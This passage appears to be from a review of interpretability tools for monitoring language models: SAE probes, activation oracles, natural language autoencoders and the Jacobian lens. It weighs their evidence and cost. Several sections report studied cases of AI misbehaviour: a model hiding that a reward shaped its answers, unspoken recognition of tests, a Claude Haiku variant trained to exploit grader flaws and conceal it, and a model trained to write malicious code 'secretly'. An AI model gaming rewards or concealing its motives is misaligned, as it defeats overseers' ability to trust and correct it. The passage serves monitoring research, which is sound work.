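Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes on 113 existing datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They trained logistic regression on the 16 or 128 SAE features that differed most between the two classes. For each dataset, they used validation data to choose the best of five ordinary kinds of probe, then chose again with the SAE probes included. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was chosen for 14 datasets when available, but including SAE probes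 slightly lowered average performance on the test data.

The researchers had expected SAEs to help in harder conditions because a feature, although it cannot contain information about a text that the activation lacks, might make a useful direction easier to find from a few examples. On average, SAEs did not help when there were as few as two training examples, when classes were very unequal or when labels were wrong. When the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance in language, SAE probes often did worse than ordinary logistic regression. SAEs helped the researchers find misleading patterns and labelling errors in datasets, but simpler methods gave similar results.

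The evidence on steering is more disputed. On AxBench's scale from 0 to 2, which combines fluency, relevance and the presence of the concept, SAEs scored 0.165, the difference in means 0.239 and prompting the model 0.894. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses AxBench's ratings with text from Stack Exchange forums and argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. Better steering would not show that SAEs are better monitors, because the best direction for changing an output often differs from the best one for detecting a concept. In AxBench, using labels to choose SAE features greatly improved detection but slightly reduced the steering score.

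SAEs are more useful for finding structure that nobody has specified. Engels and colleagues found their circles by grouping SAE features with similar directions. The grouping was necessary because an SAE tends to cover a circle with many features, each active on part of it, so someone who inspected the features one by one might miss the circle. The circles for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 groups on a combined measure of irreducibility.

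### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models to answer questions about conversations, perform classification tasks and predict the text around an activation. In one example, a model played a game in which the user had to guess the word "tree" and the model could never write it. The oracle identified the model's goal and the secret word. Oracles with narrow training could handle quite different tasks, and adding more kinds of training improved them further.

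Unlike a probe, an oracle does not need new training for every question. But correct answers don't necessarily show that it reads anything beyond the text. An activation contains a lot of information about the words before it, so an oracle could reconstruct those words and guess the answer from them. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this a serious obstacle to evaluation. An auditor who has the transcript could more easily give it to an ordinary language model and get the same guess. The paper recommends better training conversations, activations from several layers and tokens, and text that the studied model wrote. It says the largest gains will probably come from a better unsupervised training task.

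The question can also influence the oracle's answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles with a simple recipe and found that rewording a question changed scores by up to 10%. One oracle gave a made-up reason for the model's behaviour that had nothing to do with the conversation. Asking whether a model is hiding a goal suggests a plausible story for the oracle to complete, so any test should include models with no hidden goal.

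### Turning activations into text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no question. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the one under study. The verbaliser receives one activation in place of a token's embedding and writes a description. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average squared error,

L = average of ‖h − reconstruction‖²,

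by directly fitting the reconstructor and by rewarding the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to small errors.

At first, copies of the model produce nonsense, because they have never received a middle-layer activation as an input token. The Anthropic researchers therefore began by training both on summaries of text that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote. They measure progress by the fraction of variance explained,

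1 − L/(average squared distance from the mean activation).

The score is 0 for a reconstruction that always returns the mean and 1 for a perfect one. It was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial training and 0.6 to 0.8 after the full training.

A description can allow good reconstruction even if it contains false claims or the two models have learned to use its words as a private code. To test for a private code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered them and translated them into French, which reduced the variance explained only slightly. False details are a bigger problem. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA's description included a source that the text did not mention. Broad themes were more reliable than specific claims, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. On average, deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than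 deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

The researchers also tested descriptions by editing them. In one experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but according to the system prompt, even numbers would earn a reward. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation, reconstructed an activation from each version, and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random vector. This is better evidence than a plausible description alone, but the original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to occur through Claude's public interface.

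NLAs can also find signs that a model recognises a test without mentioning it. The researchers used them to describe the activations at 50 random tokens from each response, and counted the response if any description indicated such recognition. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never mentioned a test. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions were positive, both about designing evaluations. These rates depend heavily on the number of tokens, since one mistaken description in 1,000 would produce false positives in about 5% of responses. A sample this small can also miss the relevant tokens. In a blackmail test, the method found recognition less often than it appeared in the model's own words.

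The strongest evidence for open search comes from an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers had trained it to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide this. Software agents with an NLA could discover this motive without access to the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. The NLA mainly helped agents recognise the common cause of the odd behaviours they found, and did not significantly increase the number they found. It also helped agents that could search all the training data, but not those that could search only the early training documents, which described the flaws, because search alone already worked well there. The developers adjusted the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which seems reasonable but makes independent replication more valuable.

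NLAs take too much compute for constant monitoring. Training one for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, not counting the initial training. The trained NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing each token of a 10,000-token conversation means generating about five million tokens.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens uses the model's own vocabulary to describe an activation. It estimates how a small change at one layer would affect the model's output now and later, and lists the words that the activation makes more likely. For layer ℓ, Gurnee and colleagues compute

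J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t),

over 1,000 prompts, all tokens t, and all tokens t′ from t onward. This gives one matrix for each layer. To read an activation, they multiply it by the matrix, then apply the model's usual normalisation and its final step, which scores every word in the vocabulary.

An older method, the logit lens, skips the matrix and applies the final step directly to the activation. Suppose an activation in a middle layer is (1, 0), and the final step scores "house" by the first entry and "rabbit" by the second. The logit lens returns "house". If the later layers usually swap the two entries, the matrix turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), and the Jacobian lens returns "rabbit". The researchers average over many prompts to find what an activation generally makes the model more likely to produce, rather than its effect in one context.

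When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. In a model trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". In some safety tests it showed "fake" and "fictional", and removing those representations sometimes revealed harmful behaviour not seen before. These interventions are better evidence than the word lists, because a reader can find a plausible explanation for almost any short list of words.

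The lens captures only part of what a model computes. Anthropic reports that the representations the lens finds influence some kinds of reasoning, but that Claude still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts when researchers suppressed them. A concept's absence from the lens's output is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it. The basic method also handles only single-token concepts, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Hugging Face's *J-Space* is an attempt to reproduce a small example on an open model. It is useful for learning the method but doesn't systematically test its accuracy.

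The lens also provides a direction for every word in the vocabulary, without the need for contrasting prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words and activations of 4,096 numbers, scoring every word takes about 400 million multiplications per activation. Scoring one word takes no more computation than a linear probe. But a word's direction measures how strongly the activation pushes the model toward producing that word, which may differ from the concept an operator wants to detect, so the operator would still have to test the direction on labelled texts.

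### Constant monitoring and open search

A linear probe is the best starting point for monitoring a known concept in every conversation. It takes the least computation, and the operator can measure its error rates directly on labelled examples. AxBench and the 113-dataset comparison give little reason to replace it with an SAE. An oracle or NLA would take far more computation, and someone would still have to turn its text into a decision.

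In an open search, the investigator doesn't yet know what to label. If the concept is likely to be a single word, the Jacobian lens can scan many tokens with moderate compute. An NLA can express more complicated ideas and suits short passages where the model has done something strange. An activation oracle is more useful once the investigator has a specific question. After any of these tools suggests a concept, the investigator can collect examples of it, train a probe and measure the probe's accuracy on new conversations.

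How much these tools reveal beyond the transcript is still disputed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on the tests they used to track the NLA's progress. They also accept that linear probes or a follow-up question might detect a model's unspoken awareness that it is being tested, but they did not compare those methods with the NLA. Most of the evidence for NLAs and the Jacobian lens comes from Anthropic's experiments on its own models. A fairer comparison would give the same cases to a probe, a text-only monitor and each of these tools, including cases where the model has nothing to hide.
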